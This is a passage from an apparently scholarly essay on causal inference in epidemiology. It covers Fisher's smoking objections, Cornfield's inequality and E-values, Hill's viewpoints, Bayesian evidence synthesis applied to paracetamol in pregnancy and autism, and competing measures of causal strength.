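These were case-control studies, which start with people who are already ill and ask about their past. Poor memories or unrepresentative comparison patients can distort the results. Cohort studies avoid much of this by recording people's habits first and then waiting to see who falls ill. Hammond and Horn followed some 188,000 American men and found annual lung cancer death rates of 104 per 100,000 among smokers and 10 among non-smokers (reprinted in Poole, *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*). Among the British doctors Doll and Hill followed, the rate also rose with the amount smoked, from 47 per 100,000 for light smokers to 166 for heavy ones.

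Fisher accepted that smoking and lung cancer were associated, but not the conclusion that smoking caused the cancer. Fisher (1957), in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, proposed two alternatives. A pre-cancerous condition might irritate people and lead them to smoke for comfort, or genes might influence both smoking and lung cancer. He thought the genetic explanation more likely, and he had some evidence that genes influence smoking. Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, reported that smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 pairs of identical German twins (24 per cent) and in 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (51 per cent). When a critic suggested that identical twins copy each other, Fisher (1958), in *Cancer and Smoking*, reported that habits differed in only 4 of 27 pairs of identical twins separated at or soon after birth, about the same proportion as in pairs who grew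 up together.

By then some nineteen studies agreed with Doll and Hill. Fisher called them "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind", and the three-hypothesis example shows why that is a serious objection. If a gene explains the first study, it explains the other eighteen. He gave the same reply to the findings that heavy smokers had more cancer than light smokers, and that people who gave up smoking came to resemble non-smokers or light smokers. He thought these findings only restated the association, and any theory that explained it would explain them too.

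This seems right about repetition but too hasty about the other two facts. A genetic theory can explain them only by adding that the gene also governs how much people smoke, and that people with a milder form of it are more likely to give up. Each addition could be true, but it makes the theory less probable, whereas the causal theory leads us to expect both facts without any additions. Fisher's best counter-evidence was of this more specific kind. In the 1950 study, fewer of the cancer patients than of the others said they inhaled, which is hard to explain if smoke causes the disease.

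Changes over time also counted against the gene. Lung cancer deaths had risen fifteenfold in 25 years, and a population's genes do not change enough in that time to explain such a rise. *Causation, mediation and explanation* treats this trend as effectively refuting Fisher's hypothesis. Fisher had never claimed that genes explained the rise. He argued that smoking did not explain it either, since women's smoking had increased much more than men's while their lung cancer had increased less. But lung cancer takes decades to develop, and women had taken up smoking later than men.

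### Cornfield's inequality

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered Fisher by asking how strong the hidden factor would have to be. Suppose that smoking has no effect and that some factor, such as a gene, is responsible for the whole association. Let p₁ be the proportion of smokers who have the factor and p₀ the smaller proportion of non-smokers who do. Let a be the risk of lung cancer with the factor and b the lower risk without it. Since smoking does nothing, a and b are the same for smokers and non-smokers, and the relative risk that researchers observe is

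R = [p₁a + (1 − p₁)b] / [p₀a + (1 − p₀)b]

Now multiply the bottom line by p₁/p₀. The result is p₁a + (p₁/p₀)(1 − p₀)b. Its first term equals the first term of the top line. Its second term is at least as large as the second term of the top line, because p₁/p₀ is greater than 1 and 1 − p₀ is greater than 1 − p₁. The top line is therefore never more than p₁/p₀ times the bottom line, and so

p₁/p₀ ≥ R

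If smokers have nine times the risk, a factor that explains the association must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If one in ten non-smokers has it, at least nine in ten smokers must have it. If more than one in nine non-smokers has it, it cannot explain the association, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would need to have it.

Actual candidates fell well short. In a study by Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, the neurotic trait most strongly linked to smoking was a frequent urge to smash things for no good reason. Poole notes that it was only 2.6 times as common among smokers, so it could not explain a ninefold risk. Fisher's twin data showed that genes influence smoking, but not how much more common any gene is among smokers. Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, compares the twin percentages, about 2 to 1,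 with the required 9 to 1, but admits that they measure a different thing. According to Schield, Fisher never replied to the inequality. Later twin studies and direct measurements of genotypes found that genetic differences contributed too little to lung cancer to explain the correlation, according to the statistics blog StatsChat (2013).

The inequality changes the Bayesian calculation because "a hidden factor causes both" covers every possible factor, strong or weak, and an observed ninefold risk rules out all those less than nine times as common among smokers. Suppose a reasoner thinks that only one shared factor in a hundred would be that much more common among smokers, but that one real cause in five would raise the risk ninefold. The size of the association then has a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of causation. With priors of 0.5 for causation and 0.3 for a shared factor, and coincidence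 already ruled out, this raises the credence in causation from 0.625 to 0.97, as far as the randomised trial did.

So the ceiling holds only if the hidden factor can be as strong as the correlation requires. If someone has views about how strong such factors usually are, a large enough correlation can raise the probability of causation above the ceiling. But those views don't come from the observed association. Someone who thinks ninefold causes are as rare as ninefold confounders gets a Bayes factor of 1 and stays at 0.625. The argument is persuasive about smoking because people know of many differences between smokers and non-smokers, and few are as large as ninefold. Hill also put strength of association first when he listed his viewpoints on causation in 1965.

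Poole criticises Cornfield and colleagues for thinking that the difference between two risks, unlike their ratio, gave no useful limit on a confounder. In the same set-up, the difference in risk is (a − b)(p₁ − p₀). Since a − b cannot exceed 1, the factor's prevalence must differ between the groups by at least the difference in risk. In Hammond and Horn's study, smokers died of coronary disease at only 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, so the bad-temper trait, which was 2.6 times as common among smokers, seemed able to explain the excess. But the trait was present in 2.0 per cent of smokers and 0.8 per cent of non-smokers, a gap of 1.2 percentage points, while the risk of coronary death over the study's 44 months differed by 1.3 points. The trait could not have explained the whole difference even if it had killed everyone who had it. Poole conjectures that this oversight delayed agreement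 that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General stated without qualification only in 1979.

### The E-value and its critics

Cornfield's inequality limits how common the confounder is. Schlesselman proved a matching limit in 1978, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) records: the factor must also multiply the risk of the disease by at least R. Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, state the classical condition with both parts. Meeting both is still not enough. Let c be the ratio p₁/p₀ and d the number by which the factor multiplies the risk. The largest relative risk that the factor can produce by itself is

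cd / (c + d − 1)

In an example from *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015), c is 5.5 and d is 3.1. Although both are greater than 3, a confounder with these values could produce a relative risk of at most 2.24, so it could not explain away an observed relative risk of 3. To explain away smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer, a factor ten times as common among smokers would have to multiply that risk by at least 81.

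VanderWeele and Ding turned this formula into a single number in 2017. Their E-value is the smallest strength that would be enough if c and d were equal. Setting both to E and solving for the observed relative risk R gives

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gives the example of a relative risk of 3.6, which has an E-value of 6.66. The ninefold risk has an E-value of about 17.5, and a relative risk of 1.2 has one of only 1.7. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* notes that the odds ratio approximates the relative risk when a disease is rare, so the odds ratio of 14 from the 1950 study has an E-value of about 27.6.

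The E-value is easy to calculate, but Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, objects that it gives only a threshold, while the reader wants to know how plausible it is that a confounder reaches it. Costa treats the bias from confounding as an unknown multiplier with its own prior, and calculates the probability that it exceeds the E-value. Across 11 published associations, this probability was about 0.004 for the strongest (E-value 4.25) and around 0.5 for some weak ones (E-values between 1.32 and 1.39). Changing the prior affected the results for weak associations most. The data cannot separate the true effect from the bias, so the separation depends on the prior.

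However, Costa's probabilities are probably too low. The E-value is the strength that each of the two associations needs, but the multiplier in Costa's model combines them, so a multiplier equal to the observed relative risk is enough to explain it fully. An E-value of 4.25 corresponds to a relative risk of about 2.4. Costa's main prior gives a probability of about 0.4 per cent to a bias of 4.25 or more, but about 8 per cent to a bias of 2.4 or more.

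Supporters of the E-value also worry about misuse. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to name the confounders they have in mind and to compare the E-value with the associations of factors that they or others have measured. A study with an E-value of 2 looks fragile if age or income has associations that strong, and fairly solid if no measured factor comes close. A larger study would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but not the uncertainty due to confounding.

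## How do trials, mechanisms and other kinds of evidence add up?

When a larger study would have the same confounding, researchers can look for a different kind of evidence. They might compare workers hired before and after a factory changed its process, test a chemical on cells, or check whether people who take more of a drug suffer more harm. Each of these observations can raise our credence in a causal claim, though none entails it.

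The best-known list of such evidence comes from the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who had studied smoking with Doll. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) named nine "viewpoints": strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He refused to treat them as rules of proof and said that "none can be required as a sine qua non". He meant them to help decide whether there is "any other answer equally, or more, likely than cause and effect". Hill assigned no probabilities, but his question is close to asking for a Bayes factor. Under any of the viewpoints, an observation supports causation only if the rival explanations (chance, reverse causation and a common cause) predict it less well than causation does.

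### Which viewpoints count against the rivals?

Hill thought that experiment could give the strongest support for a causal claim. His examples were reducing the dust in a workshop, changing a lubricating oil and giving up cigarettes, so he did not mean only randomised trials. If something other than the dust were making the workers ill, removing the dust should leave the illness rate unchanged.

A strong association is hard to explain by a common cause alone because, by Cornfield's inequality, the common cause would have to be at least as strongly associated with the exposure. Even in the early twentieth century, chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer at some 200 times the rate of workers without special exposure to tar or oil, and it is hard to think of any other habit or trait that is 200 times as common among sweeps. Hill admitted that diet or lack of exercise could more easily explain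 the much weaker association between smoking and coronary disease. But he did not count a weak association as evidence against a causal link, since the meningococcus causes meningitis even though few carriers get the disease.

A biological gradient, or dose-response curve, is better evidence against chance than against a common cause. Among the doctors whom Doll and Hill followed, lung cancer deaths rose with the amount smoked. Chance would rarely produce death rates that rise from light to moderate to heavy smokers. A confounder would have to increase with smoking to produce the same pattern, and some do, since people who smoke more may also drink more.

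Specificity, where an association is limited to particular people and diseases, can be very persuasive evidence of causation. Among about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when national rates predicted one death, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when national rates predicted less than one. Deaths from other cancers matched expectation, and so did deaths from other causes (67 against an expected 72). Poverty or generally bad health would have raised those figures too. The excess occurred only among men who worked in the chemical processes, and there was none among men who joined after the refinery changed those processes in 1923. Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept this as proof of a hazard, even though nobody had identified the substance responsible. But many causes are less specific,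 such as milk, which could once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid.

The remaining viewpoints do less to distinguish causal from noncausal associations. Temporality rules out reverse causation, but a common cause can easily produce X before Y. It is also the one viewpoint that looks like a necessary condition, despite Hill's remark, because an effect cannot precede its cause. Plausibility depends on what biologists know at the time. Hill recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on the vermin of an emigrant ship, but lice do carry typhus. Checking for coherence, meaning whether a claim fits the known facts about a disease, is mostly useful when the claim doesn't fit. Analogy is better understood as a reason for a higher prior. After thalidomide, doctors could reasonably start out more suspicious of the next drug used in pregnancy.

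An association is consistent if different people have found it in different places and at different times. Hill warned that repeating a study does not always strengthen the evidence. He took an example from the statistician Heady, in which researchers test whether domestic crises bring on perforated ulcers by comparing ulcer patients with patients in hospital for a hernia operation. A man whose wife has just left him can put off a hernia operation but not treatment for a perforated ulcer, so the hernia ward will contain too few men with recent crises, whether or not crises cause ulcers. Every hospital that repeats the study will get the same misleading answer. Hill gave much more weight to similar results from different methods, such as the 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies that linked smoking to lung cancer.

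### When does a second study add anything?

Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.1 in a causal link. She reads a study that found an association. Studies of this kind always find one if the link exists, and find one a fifth of the time if it does not. The Bayes factor is therefore 1 divided by 0.2, or 5. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, and her credence rises to about 0.36.

A second study of the same quality also reports an association. If the two studies' errors are independent, their Bayes factors multiply, the odds become 25 to 9, and her credence rises to about 0.74. But if the second study is bound to repeat any error in the first, its result was certain given the first, whether or not the link exists. Its Bayes factor is then 1, and her credence stays at 0.36.

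Real studies mostly fall in between. Suppose that half of the false reports come from a flaw in the design, which has a 1 in 10 chance of being present and produces a false report in every study that uses the design. The other half come from bad luck, independently in each study. If there is no link, two studies both report an association with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or 0.111. The Bayes factor for the pair is 9 and her credence becomes 0.5. Further studies of this kind can never push the factor above 10, because the flaw alone creates a 1 in 10 chance that they all report a false association. A hundred of them would leave her credence at about 0.53. After the first two, one study with a different design and the same Bayes factor of 5 would raise it from 0.5 to 0.83.

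*EA3*, a paper on combining appraisals of evidence, gives a formula that shrinks each study's contribution according to how far we trust it, then multiplies the contributions together. If the researcher sets her trust in the first study at one half, its contribution drops from 5 to about 2.7. The multiplication assumes that the studies are independent, so even careful trust scores do not correct for a mistake that all the studies share.

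### A network for drug harms

Evidence is harder to combine when it comes from different kinds of study, such as a trial, a cell experiment and a survey. Landes, Osimani and Poellinger proposed a Bayesian network for combining such evidence in *Epistemology of Causal Inference in Pharmacology* (2018), and De Pretis, Landes and Osimani developed it further in *E-Synthesis* (2019). A Bayesian network is a diagram of propositions in which arrows show which probabilities depend directly on which others. In their network, the arrows represent relations of evidence, unlike the arrows in a causal graph.

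At the top is the hypothesis that a certain drug causes a certain harm in a certain population. Below it are six indicators of causation, which De Pretis and colleagues derive from Hill's viewpoints:

- difference-making: changing the drug changes the harm
- probabilistic dependence: drug and harm are correlated
- a dose-response relationship
- a steep rate of growth in that relationship
- a mechanism leading from drug to harm
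- the right order in time

The reports of individual studies are at the bottom, and each bears on the hypothesis only through an indicator. Randomised trials can provide evidence about difference-making, case-control studies only about the statistical indicators, and laboratory work mainly about mechanisms.

Further nodes, for reliability and relevance, modify how much a report counts. Reliability is whether the study was good enough to get its own result right, and relevance is whether that result carries over to the population in question. In the 2018 version, a study was either fully reliable or worthless. De Pretis and colleagues split reliability into sample size, duration, adjustment for confounders, blinding, randomisation, use of a placebo and the sponsor's interests, and set relevance aside for simplicity.

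The treatment of reliability comes from a model by Bovens and Hartmann, in which an unreliable source answers at random. Surprisingly, two reports from one source can then be stronger evidence than one report from each of two sources. Suppose each source has a 10 per cent chance of being reliable, and otherwise says "yes" at random a fifth of the time. Two yeses from one source give a Bayes factor of about 3.8, while one yes from each of two sources gives only about 2.4. A random source seldom says yes twice, so the repetition suggests that the source is reliable. Repetition helps this much only when an unreliable source errs at random, and in Heady's hospitals the error was the same every time.

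Some indicators support a causal claim much more strongly than others. De Pretis and colleagues treat difference-making as conclusive, since a drug that does not cause the harm cannot make a difference to it. A causal link guarantees a mechanism, so if there is definitely no mechanism, the causal claim must be false. But they give a drug that does not cause the harm a 0.5 chance of having a mechanism that leads towards it anyway, so knowing for certain that there is a mechanism has a Bayes factor of 2 (1/0.5). Without a causal link, the right order in time has a probability of 0.75 (1 if there is a mechanism, 0.5 if not), so its Bayes factor is only 1.33.

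They tested the network on the debated claim that paracetamol causes asthma, using three priors that reflected how little experts suspected the drug when the idea was first proposed.

| Evidence taken in so far | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.005 | Prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reports on mechanisms | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Trial of paracetamol against ibuprofen | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0007 |
| Birth cohort with two levels of use | 0.153 | 0.083 | 0.018 |
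| Nine further studies | 0.716 | 0.556 | 0.200 |

The six laboratory reports doubled the odds, which is the most that any number of such reports could do on these settings. The trial gave 27,065 children either paracetamol or ibuprofen and found no clear difference in hospital admissions for asthma or bronchiolitis. It lasted four weeks, had no placebo and had a drug company as its sponsor, and the model still let it cut the odds to about 36 per cent of their previous value. (One line of the published arithmetic enters a zero where the trial's blinding and randomisation should both score 1. With that corrected, the odds would fall to about 27 per cent.)

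The birth cohort study had by far the largest effect on the model's result. In it, frequent use of paracetamol late in pregnancy was associated with about twice the odds of wheezing in the child, and the model multiplied the odds of a causal link by about 25. That seems too large an increase for one observational study. De Pretis and colleagues gave the study the maximum scores for adjustment and sample size, and with those scores their formula gives zero probability that the reported dose-response relationship is an error.

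Together, the evidence multiplies the odds by about 250, whatever the prior. De Pretis and colleagues chose the studies to show how the model works and warn against reading much into the final figures. The figures are also only credences. As they point out, the network cannot represent the strength of causation, so 0.716 would mean the same whether paracetamol caused 1 per cent of childhood wheezing or half of it.

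### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Some philosophers think mechanisms matter much more than a doubling of the odds suggests. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that the health sciences base their causal claims on evidence of both mechanisms and probabilistic dependence, a view now known as the Russo–Williamson thesis. According to a summary from the University of Kent, where Williamson teaches, establishing a causal claim "typically requires" evidence that the cause makes a difference and evidence of a mechanism that explains the difference.

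Evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanism make up for each other's weaknesses. A correlation between X and Y may come from a common cause, but a known mechanism by which X could cause Y makes that less likely. A drug's mechanism may be real but outweighed by its other effects, which a trial can detect. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol as its makers intended, and they expected it to prevent heart attacks. But in a trial of about 15,000 patients, 93 people died on torcetrapib and 59 died without it.

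Critics object mostly to making mechanisms a requirement. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), Broadbent distinguishes a "mechanistic stance", which allows us to infer causation only once we have identified the mechanism, from a "black box stance", which allows epidemiologists to infer it without worrying about mechanisms. He considers the mechanistic stance bad methodology. Hill's nickel refinery example fits Broadbent's view, since nobody knew what in the process caused the cancers.

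Olaf Dammann surveys several replies and revisions in *Etiological Explanations*. Donald Gillies weakened the requirement so that a mechanism need only be plausible, not confirmed. Phyllis Illari distinguished evidence *of* a mechanism from evidence *from* laboratory work on mechanisms. A defender of the thesis can apply her distinction to the nickel case. The excess appeared only in men who worked with the chemicals, in the parts of the body exposed by inhalation, and it disappeared for men hired after the process changed. This is evidence that some mechanism existed, although it doesn't show how the mechanism worked.

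That reply saves the thesis but makes it less demanding, because any good enough statistical evidence now counts as evidence of a mechanism too. A large randomised trial would satisfy both halves of the thesis by itself. The thesis is then only a claim about what a causal link implies, and E-Synthesis already includes that claim. In E-Synthesis, a causal link guarantees a mechanism, so whatever raises the probability of the link raises the probability of a mechanism.

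Philosophers also disagree about what the thesis implies about causation itself. Weber argued in 2009 that Giere's probabilistic theory of causation can explain why scientists use evidence of mechanisms. Darby and Williamson replied in *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality*, using the case of medical imaging. They argued that a theory which defines causation only by difference-making, or only by mechanisms, cannot explain why we would need the other kind of evidence.

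### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

In August 2025, Prada, Ritz, Bauer and Baccarelli published a review of 46 studies of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States, where it is often sold as Tylenol) in pregnancy and children's development. According to *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, most of the studies in that review reported a positive association. On 22 September President Trump told pregnant women to avoid the drug because of autism. The US Food and Drug Administration said it would add a warning to the label, but told doctors that nobody had established a causal relationship. The European Medicines Agency, the British and Canadian regulators, and the American and British colleges of obstetricians continued to support its use.

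No large randomised trial exists, and D’Antonio, Flacco and colleagues (2026), in *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment*, think one is impracticable. The proposed mechanisms include oxidative stress and hormone disruption, but they are supported mostly by evidence from animals and cell cultures. In E-Synthesis terms, the difference-making indicator has no direct evidence and the mechanism indicator could at most double the odds, so the case depends on observational studies.

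The largest is a Swedish study by Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) of 2.48 million children. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* reports that 1.42 per cent of the exposed children had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33 per cent of the others, a hazard ratio of 1.05. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups receive a diagnosis over time. This result should hardly change anyone's mind. For a hidden factor to explain the association, Cornfield's inequality requires only that it be at least 1.05 times as common among the mothers who took paracetamol, and women who take painkillers differ from other women in many ways. For example, they are more likely to have had a fever, which may itself affect the child's development.

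The Swedish researchers then compared siblings whose mother had taken paracetamol in one pregnancy but not the other, and the association disappeared. Siblings share a mother, a home and many genes, so these could not confound the comparison. Researchers in four other places have since made similar comparisons.

| Place | Children | Recorded use in pregnancy | Autism, exposed against unexposed siblings |
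|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.48 million | 7.5% | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| Japan | 217,602 | 39% | 0.86 (0.64 to 1.16) |
| Taiwan | 2 million | prescriptions | no association overall |
| Denmark | 1.5 million | 2.1%, prescriptions | 1.09, not significant |
| Hong Kong | 124,333 | prescriptions | no association |

The Danish study, *Acetaminophen Exposure During Pregnancy and the Risk of Autism in Offspring* (Prahm, Chen, Rode and others, 2026), gave an estimate of 1.03 for the whole population and found no pattern by dose or trimester. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that an increase of more than 12 per cent is unlikely. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn’t increase risk of child’s autism or ADHD* describes the Hong Kong study. Neither study covered tablets bought without a prescription.

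That gap matters because more than half of pregnant women take paracetamol at some point. If half of the "unexposed" Danish mothers had taken it, a true ratio of 1.27 would appear as 1.27 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.27), or 1.12. The data would then be compatible with a 27 per cent increase.

Missing records also weaken the evidence from the Swedish sibling study. Earlier pooled studies put the risk ratio for autism at about 1.19, so we can compare the hypothesis that paracetamol multiplies the risk by 1.19 with the hypothesis that it has no effect. If the records were accurate and the logarithm of the hazard ratio is normally distributed, the Swedish result is about nine billion times more probable under the second hypothesis than under the first. If half of the supposedly unexposed siblings had been exposed, a true ratio of 1.19 would appear as 1.09, and the factor would fall to about 560. If three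 quarters had been exposed, it would appear as 1.04, and the factor would be only about 8. Three quarters is conceivable, since these mothers all took paracetamol in at least one other pregnancy.

The Japanese study has a wide interval and less than a tenth as many children as the Swedish one, so it gets 3 per cent of the weight when D'Antonio and colleagues pool the two sibling studies of autism. But it recorded use in 39 per cent of pregnancies, which is much closer to the real proportion. If its records were accurate, its result favours no effect over 1.19 by about 6 to 1. On the worst assumption about the Swedish records, the Japanese study provides almost as much evidence as the Swedish one. I think this is the most useful feature of the Japanese data, and the pooled figure of 0.98 doesn't show it.

 

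The Taiwanese data also cast doubt on sibling comparisons in general. According to Epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026), the hazard ratio for autism was 1.75 in families where only the older sibling had been exposed, and 0.74 where only the younger had. Paracetamol is unlikely to cause autism in first children and prevent it in second ones. Suppose instead that being the older child multiplies the rate of diagnosis by b, and paracetamol multiplies it by d. The two figures are then d × b and d ÷ b. Multiplying them cancels b and gives d² = 1.30, so d is about 1.14, with an interval from roughly 0.93 to 1.39. For ADHD, with figures of 1.33 and 0.75, the same calculation gives a d of 1.00.

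Birth order, or something associated with it, therefore made more difference than the drug. Older children may have had longer to get a diagnosis, or parents may have changed their habits after a first child's diagnosis. Any sibling study can have this problem, so five sibling studies that agree are weaker evidence than five independent ones. Still, not all the remaining biases would make the drug look safer. If mothers took paracetamol mainly in pregnancies with a fever, and fever harms development, the sibling comparison should have shown more autism among the exposed siblings, and it mostly did not.

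Careful reviewers disagreed largely because they trusted different studies. D'Antonio and colleagues made sibling comparisons their main analysis and left out studies that measured paracetamol in blood or other samples, since the people who gave samples might not be typical. Prada and colleagues included such studies. One of them, by Ji and colleagues (2020), found that the odds of autism were about 3.6 times as high in children with the most paracetamol in their umbilical-cord blood as in those with the least. Measuring cord blood avoids the problem of missing records, but it mostly shows what the mother took shortly before birth.

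The two teams even disagreed about how study quality related to the results. Prada and colleagues reported that better studies were more likely to find an association. Actu Alt Plus' *Paracétamol enceinte et autisme* (October 2026) described a re-examination of seven meta-analyses in which the risk almost vanished in the most solid studies, and Dolan's *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (2026) reported the same pattern. A reviewer who marks studies down for missing exposures will rank the Swedish registers lower than one who marks studies down for family confounding. The choice of studies also affects how decisive the data look. The two sibling studies give a pooled odds ratio of 0.98 (interval 0.93 to 1.03). The four studies that D'Antonio and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, which include those two, give 1.03 (interval 0.86 to 1.23), and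 that interval still includes the older estimate of 1.19.

*Evaluating the Role of Susceptibility Inducing Cofactors and of Acetaminophen* reaches a much stronger conclusion. It counts 22 lines of evidence and concludes that the drug, in susceptible children, causes many if not most cases of autism. The paper concedes that no single line is sufficient but calls the total overwhelming. If each line had a Bayes factor of 2 and all were independent, the combined factor would be about four million. But one line is a 2008 survey that recruited parents over the internet, and several kinds of observational study can share the same confounding by illness. If a shared flaw were as likely as in the earlier example, 22 agreeing studies would have a combined factor of at most 10.

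The sibling studies should move belief most. They make an increase as large as 19 per cent improbable, but if the Swedish records missed most of the use and the Japanese errors were separate, they do so by a factor nearer to 50 than to nine billion. None of them can exclude an increase of 1 or 2 per cent. The reviewers also gave different advice. Prada and colleagues wanted pregnant women to limit their use, while D'Antonio and colleagues warned that untreated fever is itself linked to miscarriage, premature birth and birth defects.

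## How should the strength of a cause be measured?

If paracetamol in pregnancy raised the risk of autism by 2 per cent, it would lead to about one extra diagnosis for every 3,800 exposed children, since only 1.33 per cent of the unexposed Swedish children were diagnosed. Both figures describe the same effect, but the 2 per cent is relative to the usual risk and the one in 3,800 is an absolute increase. Which of two causes is stronger can depend on which kind of measure is used.

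Griffiths and Tenenbaum give an example with two chemicals and two genes. In each experiment 60 mice get an injection and 60 do not. In the first, the gene switches on in 30 of the uninjected mice and 36 of the injected ones. In the second, it switches on in 54 of the uninjected mice and all 60 of the injected ones. Which chemical is the stronger cause?

Let x be the probability of the effect when someone brings the cause about, y its probability when someone prevents the cause, and b its probability in the whole group. In the first experiment x is 0.6 and y is 0.5, and in the second x is 1.0 and y is 0.9. Half the mice get the injection, so b is 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.95 in the second.

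| Measure | Formula | First chemical | Second chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (Eells) | x − y | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ratio (Lewis) | x / y | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Rise over the base rate (Suppes) | x − b | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Causal power (Cheng) | (x − y) / (1 − y) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Logarithmic measure (Good) | ln[(1 − y) / (1 − x)] | 0.22 | infinite |
| Bare probability (Pearl and Halpern) | x | 0.6 | 1.0 |

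The two chemicals are equally strong causes on the difference measure and Suppes's measure, but the first is stronger on the ratio measure and the second is stronger on the others. Fitelson and Hitchcock's *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength* (2011) surveys these measures and tries to characterise what each one measures.

### What each formula answers

The difference measures how many extra cases a cause produces. If the two groups of mice were alike to begin with, each chemical switched the gene on in six more of the 60 mice than would otherwise have had it on, or 10 in every 100. The ratio measures how many times as common the effect becomes. No chemical could score above 1.11 in the second experiment, because the rate without the chemical was already 0.9 and a rate cannot exceed 1.

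Causal power measures how often a cause produces its effect in cases where the effect would otherwise be absent. In the first experiment, the gene would otherwise have stayed inactive in about 30 of the injected mice, and the chemical activated it in six of them. In the second, there were only about six such mice, and the chemical activated the gene in all of them. Good's measure always ranks causes in the same order as causal power. Because it is logarithmic, the scores of independent causes add up, so two chemicals that each score 0.22 would score about 0.45 together.

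The bare probability measures how reliably the effect follows the cause, without accounting for what would have happened anyway. If a gene were on in every mouse, an injection of water would score 1.0 as a cause of the gene being on.

Suppes's measure compares the injected mice with the whole group, which includes the injected mice, so it depends on how many mice the researcher chose to inject. With 100 injected and 50 not, the first chemical would score 0.033. With 50 injected and 100 not, the same chemical would score 0.067. Sprenger thinks this disqualifies Suppes's formula as a measure of strength. That seems right, because the size of the control group should not affect how a chemical compares with no chemical.

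Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, express most of these formulas in terms of sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause is x, the probability that the effect occurs when the cause is present. Its necessity is 1 − y, the probability that the effect does not occur when the cause is absent. The difference x − y then equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1, and causal power is that difference divided by necessity. The first chemical has a sufficiency of 0.6 and a necessity of 0.5, while the second has 1.0 and 0.1. The difference is 0.1 for both because the second chemical's perfect sufficiency makes up for its low necessity.

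### Two conditions that single out the difference

Sprenger tries to choose between the measures using representation theorems, which show that any measure meeting certain conditions must have a certain form. He starts by assuming that a cause's strength depends on how probable the effect is with the cause and with some alternative to it. He also assumes that strength never falls as the first probability rises, and never rises as the second rises. Every measure in the table meets these conditions if we count the whole group as an alternative. He treats two measures as the same if they always rank causes in the same order, so a theorem determines the ranking but not the scale.

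One of his conditions is separability of effects. Suppose students can pass with honours, pass ordinarily or fail, and setting more assignments raises the chance of honours from 0.1 to 0.3. According to the condition, the extra work causes passing, with or without honours, more strongly than it causes honours if it also makes ordinary passes more likely, less strongly if it makes them less likely, and equally strongly if it doesn't change their probability.

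Suppose extra work raises the probability of honours from 0.1 to 0.3 and that of an ordinary pass from 0.60 to 0.65. The difference in probability correctly rises from 0.2 for honours to 0.25 for any pass. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.36, although the extra work helped with both kinds of pass. Causal power gives the wrong result if the probability of an ordinary pass stays at 0.6. It then rises from 0.22 for honours to 0.67 for any pass, although the extra work helped only with honours.

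Sprenger's proof starts by widening any effect to include another outcome, whose probability z the cause does not affect. This changes x to x + z and y to y + z, but separability requires the strength to stay the same. Only the difference between x and y is unchanged by every such addition, so strength can depend only on x − y.

But adding 0.4 to both probabilities turns the first mouse experiment into the second, so anyone who accepts separability must agree that the two chemicals are equally strong. A defender of causal power can therefore reject separability, and can add that 0.67 is a sensible answer about the students, since the extra work enables two thirds of those who would have failed to pass.

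The other condition concerns causal chains. Suppose a reminder letter raises the chance that a patient takes a tablet from 0.2 to 0.8, and the tablet raises the chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.6. The letter affects recovery only through the tablet. With the letter, the chance of recovery is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.5. Without it, the chance is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.2. The difference for the whole chain is 0.3, the product of the differences for the two links, 0.6 and 0.5.

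Sprenger argues that the strength of a causal chain should be the product of the strengths of its links, a property he calls multiplicativity. He proves that the only measures with this property are the difference a cause makes to the probability of its effect and measures that rank causes the same way. He wants multiplicativity because the order of the links should not matter, a chain should be no stronger than its weakest link, and adding a perfect link should not change the chain's strength. He concedes that other rules may also meet these requirements, but multiplication is the simplest, and regression coefficients along a path combine in the same way.

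The ratio does much worse here. The two links have ratios of 4 and 6, and the whole chain has a ratio of 2.5. If the letter had raised tablet-taking from 0.02 to 0.08, its ratio would still be 4, but the chain's ratio would be 1.27. So no rule can calculate the chain's ratio from the links' ratios alone. Causal power comes closer, with 0.42 as the product of the links and 0.375 for the chain, and the two are equal if nobody takes the tablet without the letter. This is a better argument for the difference than separability, because someone could find it attractive without having made up her mind about the mice.

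### What does an irrelevant effect do to strength?

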